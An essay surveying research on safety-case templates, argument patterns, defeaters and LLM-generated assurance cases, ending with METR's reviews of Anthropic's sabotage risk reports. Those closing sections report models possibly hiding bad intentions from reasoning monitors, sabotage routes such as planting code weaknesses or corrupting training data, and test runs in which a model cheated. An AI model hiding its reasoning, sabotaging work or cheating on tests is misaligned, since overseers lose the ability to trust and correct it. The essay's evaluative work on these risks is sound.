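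Their remedy is to attach details to each piece of evidence, such as who produced and approved it, what equipment they used and how long the approval took. They tried this on an example argument for a train control system with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. A program then searched for suspicious patterns and found that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report within three hours of receiving it, as well as almost all the other test reports. Doubting all of this reviewer's approvals cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%.

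That figure comes from adding two estimates to each piece of evidence: how likely it is to be correct (x), and how strongly it would support the claim if it were (v). If two pieces of evidence support a claim independently, the confidence in the claim is

1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂)

where k is the confidence the claim would deserve with no evidence at all. In another example by Hobbs and colleagues, an algorithm has test results that are 90% likely to be correct but give only 17% support, and a mathematical proof that is 50% likely to be correct but would give full support. If k is zero, confidence in the algorithm is about 58%. Making certain of the test results would raise it by less than one percentage point, while making certain of the proof would raise it to 100%. An author who sees this will spend the next week checking the proof.

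The calculation is only as good as its estimates, which Hobbs and colleagues treat as starting points to adjust, not as accurate values. They also chose the patterns to search for and worked through a single example, so they have shown what a tree leaves out but not how often engineers overlook it. Their search would suit failures like the Nimrod's, where an adviser signed off reports without reading them. But it can't find a hazard that has no claim or evidence to attach the details to.

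### Trials of argument patterns

Argument patterns, which are reusable fragments with blanks to fill in, should be easier to test than a whole way of thinking, because a researcher can give them to some engineers and withhold them from others. Much of the published work applies the patterns to an example instead of making this comparison.

While teaching Japanese software engineers, Yamamoto and Matsuno noticed that the engineers tended to make certain mistakes in assurance cases. *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case* (Yamamoto and Matsuno, 2013) proposes patterns as a remedy and evaluates them on a system that manages devices on a local computer network. In *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow*, Yamamoto (2014) did the same for a smart card system, with patterns based on diagrams of how data moves between a system's parts. Another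 Japanese report, *An Experiment on Dependability Case Development based on Argumentation Patterns* (2013), describes an experiment in writing cases with patterns whose details had previously been unclear.

These studies address the difficulty beginners have in breaking a claim down sensibly. Helping them do that is useful, but it isn't the same as helping them find more hazards. A beginner might use a pattern to produce a tidy breakdown of the three hazards she already knew about. But a pattern based on data flow could prompt her to consider each exchange of data in turn, much as a structured hazard analysis would. To show that the pattern helped her find more hazards, the researchers would need to compare the number she found with it to the number a similar beginner found without it.

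Researchers at the University of York came closer to examining omissions. They had developed a set of patterns for arguing about software safety, and *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) reports on using them in two real-world case studies. One criterion was whether the patterns could reveal "assurance deficits", or gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence in a claim. But a case study can't establish that an author who found a gap while filling in a pattern would have missed it without the pattern. York was also evaluating its own patterns.

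The student trial by Gleirscher and Carlan had a different problem, because the groups had already analysed the hazards before they saw the pattern. To test whether the pattern changes which hazards people notice, a trial would have to give it to some groups at the start, or count the hazards each group added while writing the argument.

More recent research, such as *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), has looked at having software fill in argument patterns. This could save a great deal of work, but if people notice problems because they have to write the argument themselves, they could also notice fewer of them. Habli and colleagues raise this possibility for automation in general. Researchers often treat the manual labour of a safety case as a weakness, but it may help engineers understand their system better.

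### What practitioners report

Some practitioners report that writing safety cases changes how they think. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people from the car, railway, medical device and aviation industries, including two assessors from a US federal agency. Three of the nine, including both software developers, said that writing the case gave their team a framework for thinking about safety more rigorously. One safety analyst said that writing down an argument "forces you to be more rigorous in your thinking", and described suddenly recognising an assumption for which there might be no evidence.

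Participants then rated the benefits from 1 to 5. This benefit averaged 3.86, the same as communication between developers and assessors, which seven people had mentioned. The same analyst had benefited a lot from using argument patterns. But some participants considered safety cases too flexible. They thought it dangerous that a manufacturer could overlook or leave out part of the safety problem through confirmation bias or a conflict of interest, and hard to prevent.

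Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, asked 19 practitioners how they check whether a case deserves belief. The practitioners had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance.

| Method | Number who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each step of the reasoning in turn | 5 |
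| Calculating confidence as a number, on a real system | 2 |

Seventeen of the 19 said that such checks had helped their projects, though three also remembered projects where the checks had done harm. Thirteen viewed calculating confidence negatively. They doubted that the numbers meant anything and worried that managers would trust them anyway.

Those who used defeaters generally found them valuable but did not know when to stop, because an engineer can always think of another doubt and has no criteria for completeness like those used in analysing component failures. Diemert and colleagues also heard that defeaters and ordinary claims can often be reworded as each other. For example, "the alarm may be too quiet" becomes "the alarm is loud enough", and the evidence needed is the same. If defeaters reveal more, it must therefore be because people search their memories differently when they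 read the first wording. That is plausible, and QNX's experience supports it, but it is a psychological claim that an experiment could test directly.

Checklists are the closest thing in the table to a template. Practitioners build them from standards or from their own experience, and several use them only to make sure a case covers the main topics. Nearly half had used checklists, which indicates that experienced people don't trust themselves to remember everything.

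Interviews are good evidence of what practitioners do and what they believe helps, but not of what they miss, because nobody can report a hazard they never noticed. Until an accident happened, a team that missed five hazards would be as satisfied with its method as a team that missed none. Both groups of researchers also recruited largely through their own contacts, who may be more enthusiastic than most engineers. Even if seven people remember noticing something while they wrote, that doesn't show whether spending the same time on other safety work would have helped them just as much.

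### Seven claims and how to test them

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What it Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, a report for NASA, drew seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases from published work and interviews. Several concern regulation, such as the claims that assurance cases suit modern certification problems, make certification more efficient or help a company prove that it took proper care. The claim most relevant to overlooked hazards is that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Another claim is that they organise information better, which could help people notice gaps.

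Habli and colleagues considered these claims too broad to study easily. To test whether a safety case is "more comprehensive", a researcher has to decide what it should cover more of, and compared with what. In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) built on this work by deriving more testable hypotheses, which state that a particular form of argument produces more of a particular benefit for a particular person than some alternative. A testable hypothesis about templates might be that a fixed template leads pump developers to include more hazards than a free-form argument does.

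Habli and colleagues welcomed these hypotheses but thought they didn't fit together and left out the system and its setting. They suggest, for example, that a more rigorous argument might make almost no difference for an aircraft's wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but might reduce accidents involving software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. An experiment on brakes alone would then wrongly suggest that rigour is useless everywhere.

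They also want researchers to explain how a method is supposed to work, not only whether it does. Templates might help because authors notice an empty box, because the text names a hazard they had forgotten, or because they can spend less time on layout and more on thinking. Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If the empty box matters, a template should mainly reduce the number of hazards that authors list but never assess. If the named hazards matter, a plain list of them should work just as well as the template.

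Diemert and colleagues compared their interviews with five earlier studies of practitioners, published between 2008 and 2022. All five used interviews or questionnaires, with 9 to 52 participants each. Diemert and colleagues explain that companies keep most real cases confidential, so researchers ask people about their cases instead of studying the documents. Neither the 2022 questionnaire nor the 2024 interviews tested whether one form of argument leads to fewer omissions than another. Barrett and colleagues' account of reviewing DeepMind's scheming case can't answer that question either, because they recorded many of their concerns on first reading and had no comparison team.

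### A decisive experiment

A controlled experiment could use one modest system, such as an insulin pump, and many small teams.

1. One researcher prepares a detailed description of the pump that contains 20 hazards, preferably taken from reports of real accidents. This researcher must not have seen the template, or the choice might favour it. A colleague then sorts the hazards into those that the template covers and those that it doesn't.

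2. The organisers assign teams of engineers at random. One group writes free-form safety cases and another fills in the template. Everyone has the same description, the same number of hours and an equal amount of training.

3. An assistant rewrites each finished case as a plain list of hazards, noting whether the team assessed each one, ruled it out of scope or merely mentioned it. Without this step, the scorers would recognise the template immediately.

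4. Scorers who don't know which group a list came from compare it with the 20 hazards. They judge any other hazards separately, so that a team gets credit for a real danger that the organisers had missed.

The scorers should keep separate totals for hazards inside and outside the template. Suppose that 10 of the 20 are inside it and that the average results are these invented ones:

| Group | Hazards inside the template (of 10) | Hazards outside it (of 10) | Total |
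|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Template | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Template users found two more hazards in total than free-form users did, but fewer of the hazards the template didn't mention. A regulator who expects the template to cover nearly everything might accept that tradeoff, but it would be a bad one for a new kind of system, where much of the danger lies outside any template.

A third group, given the template's hazards as a simple list and asked to write free-form cases, would make the result easier to interpret. If this group did as well as the teams with the template, the benefit would come from the list, and regulators could publish hazard tables and let developers arrange the argument as they liked. The organisers could also ask half of each group to show that the pump is safe and the other half to show that it is unsafe. That would test Leveson's claim about goals and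 separate the effect of the question from the effect of the form, which QNX's experience can't do.

Such an experiment needs more people than the student trials had. If teams typically differ by about two hazards out of ten (a guess), detecting an average difference of two hazards between groups would take about 16 teams per group. With three people per team, two groups would require nearly 100 engineers. Detecting a difference of one hazard would take about four times as many.

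Habli and colleagues doubt that companies would pay to do the same safety work twice on a real project. A laboratory experiment lasting a few days, with a small system, would avoid that expense but lose some realism. The volunteers would have no product to launch and therefore no reason to hide a hazard, so the experiment would provide little evidence about conflicts of interest. It would also need both a familiar and an unfamiliar system, for the reason Habli and colleagues give.

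They consider case studies inside companies more practical, and underused. An inexpensive case study could record, for every entry in a project's hazard log, the date and what prompted someone to add it. Researchers could then count how many hazards came up while people were writing the argument, and compare projects that used a template with projects that didn't. Those projects would differ in many other ways, but the count would at least show whether writing the argument adds hazards to the log.

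## When can a template cause omissions?

A template causes an omission when a team using it misses a hazard it would have found without the template. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it could happen when people fill in the blanks without thinking, mistake a completed template for a thorough search, or stop looking for hazards outside the template's categories. Companies that use the same template also share its gaps, which grow as the technology changes.

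### Filling in the blanks

Suppose a safety case template for a pump has a blank for how the developer has dealt with misuse by patients. An engineer can write "the manual warns against misuse" and move on without imagining a patient at home, which they would have to do if they started with an empty page. Wassyng and colleagues concede that a template "always opens the door" to "mindless compliance" of this kind. They had seen something similar with ordinary standards, where people tick off every item without considering the technical quality of the work.

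Hospital checklists give a rough idea of how much a form can differ from the work it records. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared patients' records with video of 45 planned operations in one gynaecological operating room. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed 47%. They carried out the first two stages of the checklist in every operation and the last stage in 80%, so most of the missed items were in stages they had at least started.

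The figures may not apply to safety cases, because engineers have months to prepare one, while an operating team has only minutes for its checklist. The researchers also start from clear evidence that the checklist improves patient safety, so a form can apparently do good overall even when people fill it in carelessly.

### Out of sight

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reports an experiment, first published in 1978, in which the researchers showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Both students and experienced mechanics were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out.

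People underestimate the causes of failure that a diagram leaves out, which psychologists call pruning bias. Suppose that people who see the full diagram blame the battery for 20% of failures, the ignition for 10% and "all other problems" for 5% (invented figures). People who see a diagram without the battery and the ignition should put 35% under "all other problems", but they put less. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

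Adding a box for "other hazards" to a template is therefore a weak safeguard, because people are likely to underestimate how much belongs in it. The experiments asked people to judge proportions, not to search for hazards, so they support the claim that an incomplete list looks complete better than the claim that it makes people search less. But an engineer who believes only 5% of the danger lies outside the form has little reason to spend a week looking for it.

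Teams without formal experience of safety cases have the most to gain from a template, but if pruning bias works the same way here, they are also the least likely to notice what it omits. Lee and colleagues want templates for AI partly because such teams often have to do the work.

### Shared gaps and ageing

Suppose five companies make similar pumps, and each has a 60% chance of finding a particular hazard unaided. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Suppose they then all use a template that omits the hazard, and this lowers each company's chance to 40%. The chance that all five miss it rises to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The real figure would probably be higher, because people who work from the same document tend to make the same mistakes.

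The regulator may also miss a hazard that the template omits. Wassyng and colleagues expect most developers to use a template "without much modification", so a regulator could read thirty cases without seeing that hazard mentioned.

Templates also become outdated. Wassyng and colleagues expect them to last longer than standards that prescribe a process, because what the evidence must show changes less often than the methods for producing it. This is plausible for a device with a settled purpose. For example, the requirement that an alarm wake a sleeping patient will still apply after several generations of alarm. Their expectation is less plausible when new features bring new hazards, as when manufacturers connect pumps to phones.

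Avoiding omissions is even harder for frontier AI. Lee and colleagues argue that AI systems change too quickly for developers to write each safety case from scratch. That is a good reason to reuse arguments, but the same rapid change makes those arguments out of date. The 2024 template for cyberattacks excluded attacks by AI acting on its own, and such incidents occurred within two years.

### The reply to mindless compliance

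Wassyng and colleagues think several features of their template would discourage mindless compliance. It would specify the assumptions, the evidence required and the criteria for accepting it. It would leave out product-specific details, which the developer would have to obtain during development. Every developer would use the latest approved version, so the committee could correct a flaw once for everybody.

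Acceptance criteria are the best part of this reply. If the template requires the alarm to wake 95 of 100 sleepers, an engineer can't write "adequate" in the blank. But somebody has to write good criteria, and Wassyng and colleagues themselves describe those in existing standards as "typically woefully inadequate or missing". They would rely on much the same groups that wrote those standards (industry, universities and regulators) to write better criteria. Criteria also apply only to claims already in the template.

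Requiring product details is a weaker safeguard. It makes somebody look at the actual pump, but people can copy details from a design document without thinking about them. The Nimrod's safety case was a paperwork exercise even though it concerned one particular type of aircraft.

Revising a shared template limits how long a gap in it lasts. But someone first has to discover the flaw, possibly through an accident, and the committee has to agree on new wording. FDA took more than four years to finalize its draft guidance on infusion pumps. Pumps already in use would also need to be checked again.

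Another advantage of a template, which Wassyng and colleagues could have emphasized more, is that it includes the argument. They complain that standards contain little or no rationale, so a developer can't tell why ignoring a clause would make the product worse. An engineer who can see which patients a claim in a template is meant to protect may think of others who need the same protection.

The reply is fairly convincing about hazards that the template includes and people would otherwise treat carelessly, but much less so about hazards it leaves out. Hawkins proposes that the developer stop after writing each level of an argument and look for reasons it might be wrong, which could help with the hazards left out. One such reason would be a record of a failure that the developer has argued cannot happen. A committee could build these pauses into a template, though a hurried team could treat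 them as more blanks to fill.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model illustrates how the benefits and drawbacks of a template balance, but nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

- p is the chance that a team finds a given hazard without a template.
- q is the chance that a team with a template finds a hazard inside the template's categories.
- r is the chance that a team with a template finds a hazard outside them.
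- c is the share of all the system's hazards that lie inside the categories.

A team with the template finds a share cq + (1 − c)r of the hazards, and a team without it finds p. The template therefore helps when

c(q − p) > (1 − c)(p − r)

The left side is the team's gain inside the categories, and the right side is its loss outside them. They are equal when c = (p − r) / (q − r).

Suppose p is 0.6, q is 0.9 and r is 0.4. The break-even value of c is then 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, so the template helps if it covers more than 40% of the hazards. For a system with 50 hazards, the average results would be:

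| Share of hazards inside the template | Found without it | Found with it, inside | Found with it, outside | Found with it, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 40% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 13.5 | 14 | 27.5 |

Infusion pumps probably belong near the top of the table. They have a long record of failures, and a committee that studies the record can cover most of what goes wrong. For a new technology, c may be low, and nobody can calculate it without a complete list of hazards. A regulator could estimate it roughly by checking how many recent incidents fit the template's categories. If 12 out of 20 did, c might be about 0.6. That estimate would probably be too high, because rare hazards are less likely both to have caused an incident and to have come to the committee's attention.

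A good template can also become a bad one if the system gains new hazards and the template isn't updated. Suppose a template covers 40 of a pump's 50 hazards, and new features then add 50 more hazards outside its categories. The template now covers 40 of 100, which is the break-even point.

The break-even share depends heavily on how people use the template. If mindless compliance reduces q from 0.9 to 0.7, the share rises from 40% to 67%. If people who use the template stay just as alert to hazards outside it, so that r equals p, the template helps however little it covers.

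The model also gives every hazard equal weight. With 80% coverage, people using the template find 12 more hazards inside its categories and 2 fewer outside them. If the 2 missed hazards were on average more than six times as serious as the 12 extra ones found, the template would do more harm than good. This matters for frontier AI, where people worry most about unprecedented disasters.

A team can avoid many of these omissions by listing hazards before it opens the template. If it still has a 60% chance of finding each hazard outside the template and a 90% chance of finding each one inside, it will find 34.5 of the 50 hazards on average, even when the template covers only 30% of them. This is more than it would find with the template alone or with an unaided search, but it takes more time, and a team under pressure will be tempted to skip the first step.

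### Should good arguments become fixed rules?

A regulator who likes an argument can go beyond a template and turn it into a rule. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend this for AI, with regulators starting from flexible guidelines for judging safety cases and then converting them into "hard standards", or clear-cut requirements. In their aviation example, a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a set degree of reliability. They think such standards are more objective than guidelines and improve accountability and transparency. It is unclear how far they would go, since they recommend hard standards "where appropriate" in their summary but "to the greatest extent possible" in their detailed text.

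Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are static, whereas a safety case should change with the system. They think safety cases are justified mainly by their flexibility, which lets developers fit the argument to the circumstances. Turning the arguments into fixed rules would remove that justification.

Anthropic had adopted a standard under which it would take specific measures to secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. Clymer and colleagues sketch an argument behind this standard, which is that AI systems are likely safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if their weights are secure and the company adequately monitors what they do on its servers.

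That may be a good reason for securing the weights, but it is a poor test of safety in general. A model that cannot copy itself might still help a user plan a cyberattack, and nothing would prompt a company that followed only the resulting rule to consider this. However, Clymer and colleagues offer the argument as the motive for one standard, and they discuss misuse at length elsewhere. They also want every hard standard to be explicitly linked to its argument, which would help a critic find such a gap. They want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to revoke approval if it doesn't, which partly answers the complaint that rules are static.

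The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Feakins and colleagues object mainly to standardizing the whole argument. They would welcome industry standards for particular hazards, or for parts of the capability levels that AI companies now define for themselves. They cite the car industry's ISO 26262 as a model and consider argument patterns for language models a promising research subject.

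A template for a new technology can cause omissions if a rule fixes which hazards it covers. The list would stay as it was when the rule took effect, so it would cover a smaller share of the hazards as the technology changed. A fixed rule suits a hazard that engineers already understand and can measure, such as an aircraft losing track of its position. Regulators can set a fixed test for a known hazard and still require developers to look for others.

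### Templates filled in by language models

Haddon-Cave complained about very long safety cases written by paid consultants. Language models could produce similar documents very cheaply. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could generate assurance cases that complied with a given pattern once the researchers had expressed the pattern as formal rules. The models did less well than human experts, and the researchers recommended that people stay involved. Complying with a pattern is a modest achievement, because a person can do it by filling in the blanks without thinking.

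Newer tools search a company's own files. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to help small companies comply with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. They tried it on a wildfire detection system that uses sensors and a camera. The agent starts from one of the Act's requirements and a short description of the product. It searches the company's documents, refines its searches as it learns more, and arranges what it finds into claims, arguments and evidence.

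The agent produced 70 assurance cases covering seven requirements, with 356 pieces of evidence in total. Of these, 307 cited a source in the company's files. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as signs of possible gaps in the documentation. This is a good use of automation, because a tired engineer might have covered those gaps with vague prose. But as they acknowledge, a citation doesn't show that the cited document is correct. They also trained a language model to check whether each piece of text supported the claim above it, and it was right 88% of the time on a test of no more than 30 pairs of statements.

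Because the agent starts from the Act's requirements, it has no reason to look for a danger that the Act doesn't mention. The maker of the wildfire system is also allowed to assess its own compliance, so if nobody in the company reads the 70 cases carefully, there may be no outside reviewer to notice the omission.

The most sceptical assessment is *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center. They found 14 works on such uses, eight of which described a test of whether they worked. Some tests asked a model about notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had recorded for an argument about the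 Large Hadron Collider. But the examples were small, came from academic papers and had appeared before the models' training ended, so the models might have been repeating their training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that language models were effective at this work.

Those models are out of date, and current ones would probably do much better. Graydon and Lehman's other argument is about people and doesn't depend on how capable the software is. They hold that thinking is the hard part of a safety argument and that nobody can automate it. Automation could make the thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip. Checking a finished argument is a different task from writing one, and they say nobody knows how well people do it. Better software could even make people check less carefully, because engineers have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

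They also suggest that if language models are useful because they have absorbed patterns of argument and common defeaters, it would be cheaper to give engineers the patterns and a checklist of defeaters. People would still do the thinking, but the ordinary risks of templates would return.

Missed unusual hazards remain a concern in later research. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 38 of which relied mainly on well-written instructions to a model. Recurring problems in such work included missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries and weak safety measures. A document with these faults could fill every blank in a template and still omit important hazards.

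Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that a qualified expert accept or reject each entry a language model writes, and record why. Each entry would list its sources, its assumptions and any signs of doubt. This would make it harder to approve a document without reading it, though a language model could also draft the expert's reasons. The researchers plan to measure how well the hazards are covered and how much effort the review takes. They will use medical devices whose documents are not public, so that the answers cannot have been in a model's training data.

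Language models very probably make empty compliance easier. They also weaken one part of Wassyng and colleagues' reply, because software can now supply the product details that were supposed to make an engineer look at the product. Acceptance criteria are less vulnerable when they require a physical test, such as showing that an alarm wakes 95 sleeping people. A language model cannot perform that test, although it could help someone invent the results.

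Companies have a strong motive to cut certification costs. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite a survey on European medical device rules in which 91% of respondents named these costs as a reason for withdrawing products. Cheaper paperwork could give engineers more time to look for hazards, if their employers allow it. But if Graydon and Lehman are right that thinking is the hard part, a company saves little more than the cost of typing unless it also skips the thinking, which saves almost the whole cost of a safety case.

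## Can outside review catch what the authors missed?

A template doesn't change its user's incentive to get a system into service. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date can fill in every blank and still avoid awkward subjects. Safety researchers have therefore proposed that authors also search for faults in their own argument and record what they find, and that people outside the company examine the result.

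### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, because the people who write a safety case are arguing in the system's favour. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence. But outsiders usually look at a case only now and then, mostly near the end, so Bloomfield and Rushby also want the writers to challenge their own argument at every step.

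Authors search for defeaters, the recorded doubts that QNX's engineers also used. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't justify the claim, even if the claim is true. If the claim is that an alarm wakes patients, a patient who slept through it is a rebutting defeater. If the alarm was tested only on volunteers under 30, that is an undercutting defeater.

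The authors then have to resolve each defeater. They may show that the doubt was mistaken, or change the system or the argument so that the doubt no longer applies. Some doubts can remain if the authors have examined them and consciously decided to leave them. Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for defeaters and its results to be part of the safety case, just as the hazard log is part of safety engineering.

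They also want each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. An argument based on a list of hazards is deductive only if the list is complete, and the author needs evidence that it is. The GSN template for fuel control software let the author simply assume this. If the evidence isn't available yet, software can add a claim that reads "something missing here", which stays in the diagram as a reminder.

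Another way to find doubts is to build a counter-case, an argument that the system is not safe. Someone building one for an insulin pump would have to work out which patients it could harm and how, and might think of a patient who sleeps through the alarm. The external reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case likewise set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

*Assurance 2.0* is a manifesto with worked examples and doesn't report a trial. It says safety case authors may believe their conclusion only if no credible doubt remains that would change it. They can't check this for themselves, because a credible doubt may not have occurred to them.

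### One doubt from start to finish

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate defeaters with a test oracle, the means of determining whether a test result is correct. The version below applies their example to an insulin pump, with invented details. The developer's oracle is a program that checks whether the pump delivered the right dose in each test.

1. Claim: the checking program reliably detects wrong doses.
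2. Evidence: it caught every known dosing error in last year's pump.
3. Defeater: this year's pump has a new limit on the total dose in any hour, and nobody has tried the checking program on it.
4. Investigation: engineers give the program 20 recordings in which a pump exceeds the hourly limit. It accepts all 20 as correct, so the doubt was justified.
5. Resolution: they add the limit to the program, which then rejects all 20 recordings. They also repeat every earlier test of the new pump.
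6. Record: the safety case keeps the doubt, the trial, the correction and the names of the people who approved it.

The original evidence looked strong, and Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula to explain why it wasn't. It measures how far evidence e favours a claim c over the opposite claim:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The program was equally likely to succeed on last year's pump whether or not it could handle the new limit. If both probabilities are 0.9, the result is zero, and the success is no evidence that the program can handle the new limit. If the corrected program had a 0.95 chance of rejecting all 20 recordings when the claim is true and a 0.05 chance when it is false, the result would be 0.9, close to the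 maximum of 1. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise authors to judge these probabilities as low, medium or high instead of calculating.

The whole sequence depends on someone remembering the hourly limit at step 3. Asking the team to record its doubts makes that more likely, but a team that has forgotten the limit won't record a doubt about it.

### Counting and recording doubts

Eliminative argumentation, the method QNX adopted, is based on the idea that confidence should grow as engineers eliminate reasons for doubt, not as they collect favourable evidence. Its creators at Carnegie Mellon express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number raised, such as 8 out of 10. This score is easy to understand, but it rewards a poor search. A team that raises 10 easy doubts and eliminates them all will look better than one that raises 30 and eliminates 25. QNX's experience with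 the method is encouraging, but the company had no comparison team.

Reviewers also struggle to assess doubts that the authors record carelessly. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that some published doubts, or "defeaters", amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a doubt, and turned these into a card with questions about what, why, who, when, where and how.

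Their main example is a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The argument depended on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. On the card, the authors explain that badly calibrated sensors can make each other's errors worse, causing the drone to alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. They also note that the proposed fix isn't available on all drones, and they leave the doubt unresolved.

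A completed card still needs a critical reader. This one lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a breach of a two-second limit, which makes sense only if there were other delays as well. But the figures are on the card, so a reviewer can ask about this.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems and published twelve more as examples. They leave user studies to future work, so nobody knows whether engineers with cards find more doubts than engineers without them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record many minor doubts but leave out the serious ones. A card is itself a template, and an author with a conflict of interest can misuse it in the same way.

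### METR's first review of Anthropic

An outside reviewer with access to a company's records may notice what the company left out of its report. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In each report, Anthropic argues from evidence that certain risks are low, though it doesn't call the reports safety cases.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that they posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

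METR received the full report, an internal team's review of it, samples of test data, and answers to a checklist of assumptions. Anthropic also let METR interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. The public version of the report omitted some technical details, mainly about training, that METR agreed were commercially sensitive or open to misuse.

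One of the checklist answers proved doubtful. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic relied partly on being able to monitor that reasoning. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have established this alone, but the original answer might have stood if METR had not asked.

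An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues and the published one listed 12, some of them new. Much of the drop came from Anthropic's revisions. METR's main remaining disagreement was that it thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning about them. It also thought Anthropic had paid too little attention to the possibility that a model might steer safety researchers in the wrong direction rather than spoil particular experiments. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low.

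### Hazards that METR added in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic withheld five passages from the public but showed them to METR, which thought part of one could have been published. METR pointed out some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. In its tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

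METR also found a hazard that the report's scope had excluded. Anthropic had limited its overall conclusion to the model's use inside the company, but bad behaviour might spread among the copies that customers use and then reach the internal copies. METR said this threat was "assumed away without being reasoned about". After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped this objection and seven others.

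Comparing the report with the previous one revealed another gap. Anthropic's 2025 conclusion had explicitly depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. The 2026 report no longer stated this condition, and METR wanted it back. The 2026 report also listed eight ways a model could commit sabotage instead of nine, leaving out leaks that damage the developer. METR accepted that low risk on all eight would mean low risk overall.

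A third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was more critical. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 such answers would be compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%. Anthropic followed up individually with the five employees who had first given other answers. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

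METR found this evidence inadequate but agreed, largely because of outside evidence, that the risk was very low. It also pointed out that AI might carry out all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, which could speed up progress enormously. An argument that the model could not fully automate research did not address this hazard.

### The August 2026 report

By July 2026, Anthropic's safety policy also had a threshold for faster AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a company reaches it when its AI progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

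In its public report for August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

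In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the same week, as Cotra notes, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster research.

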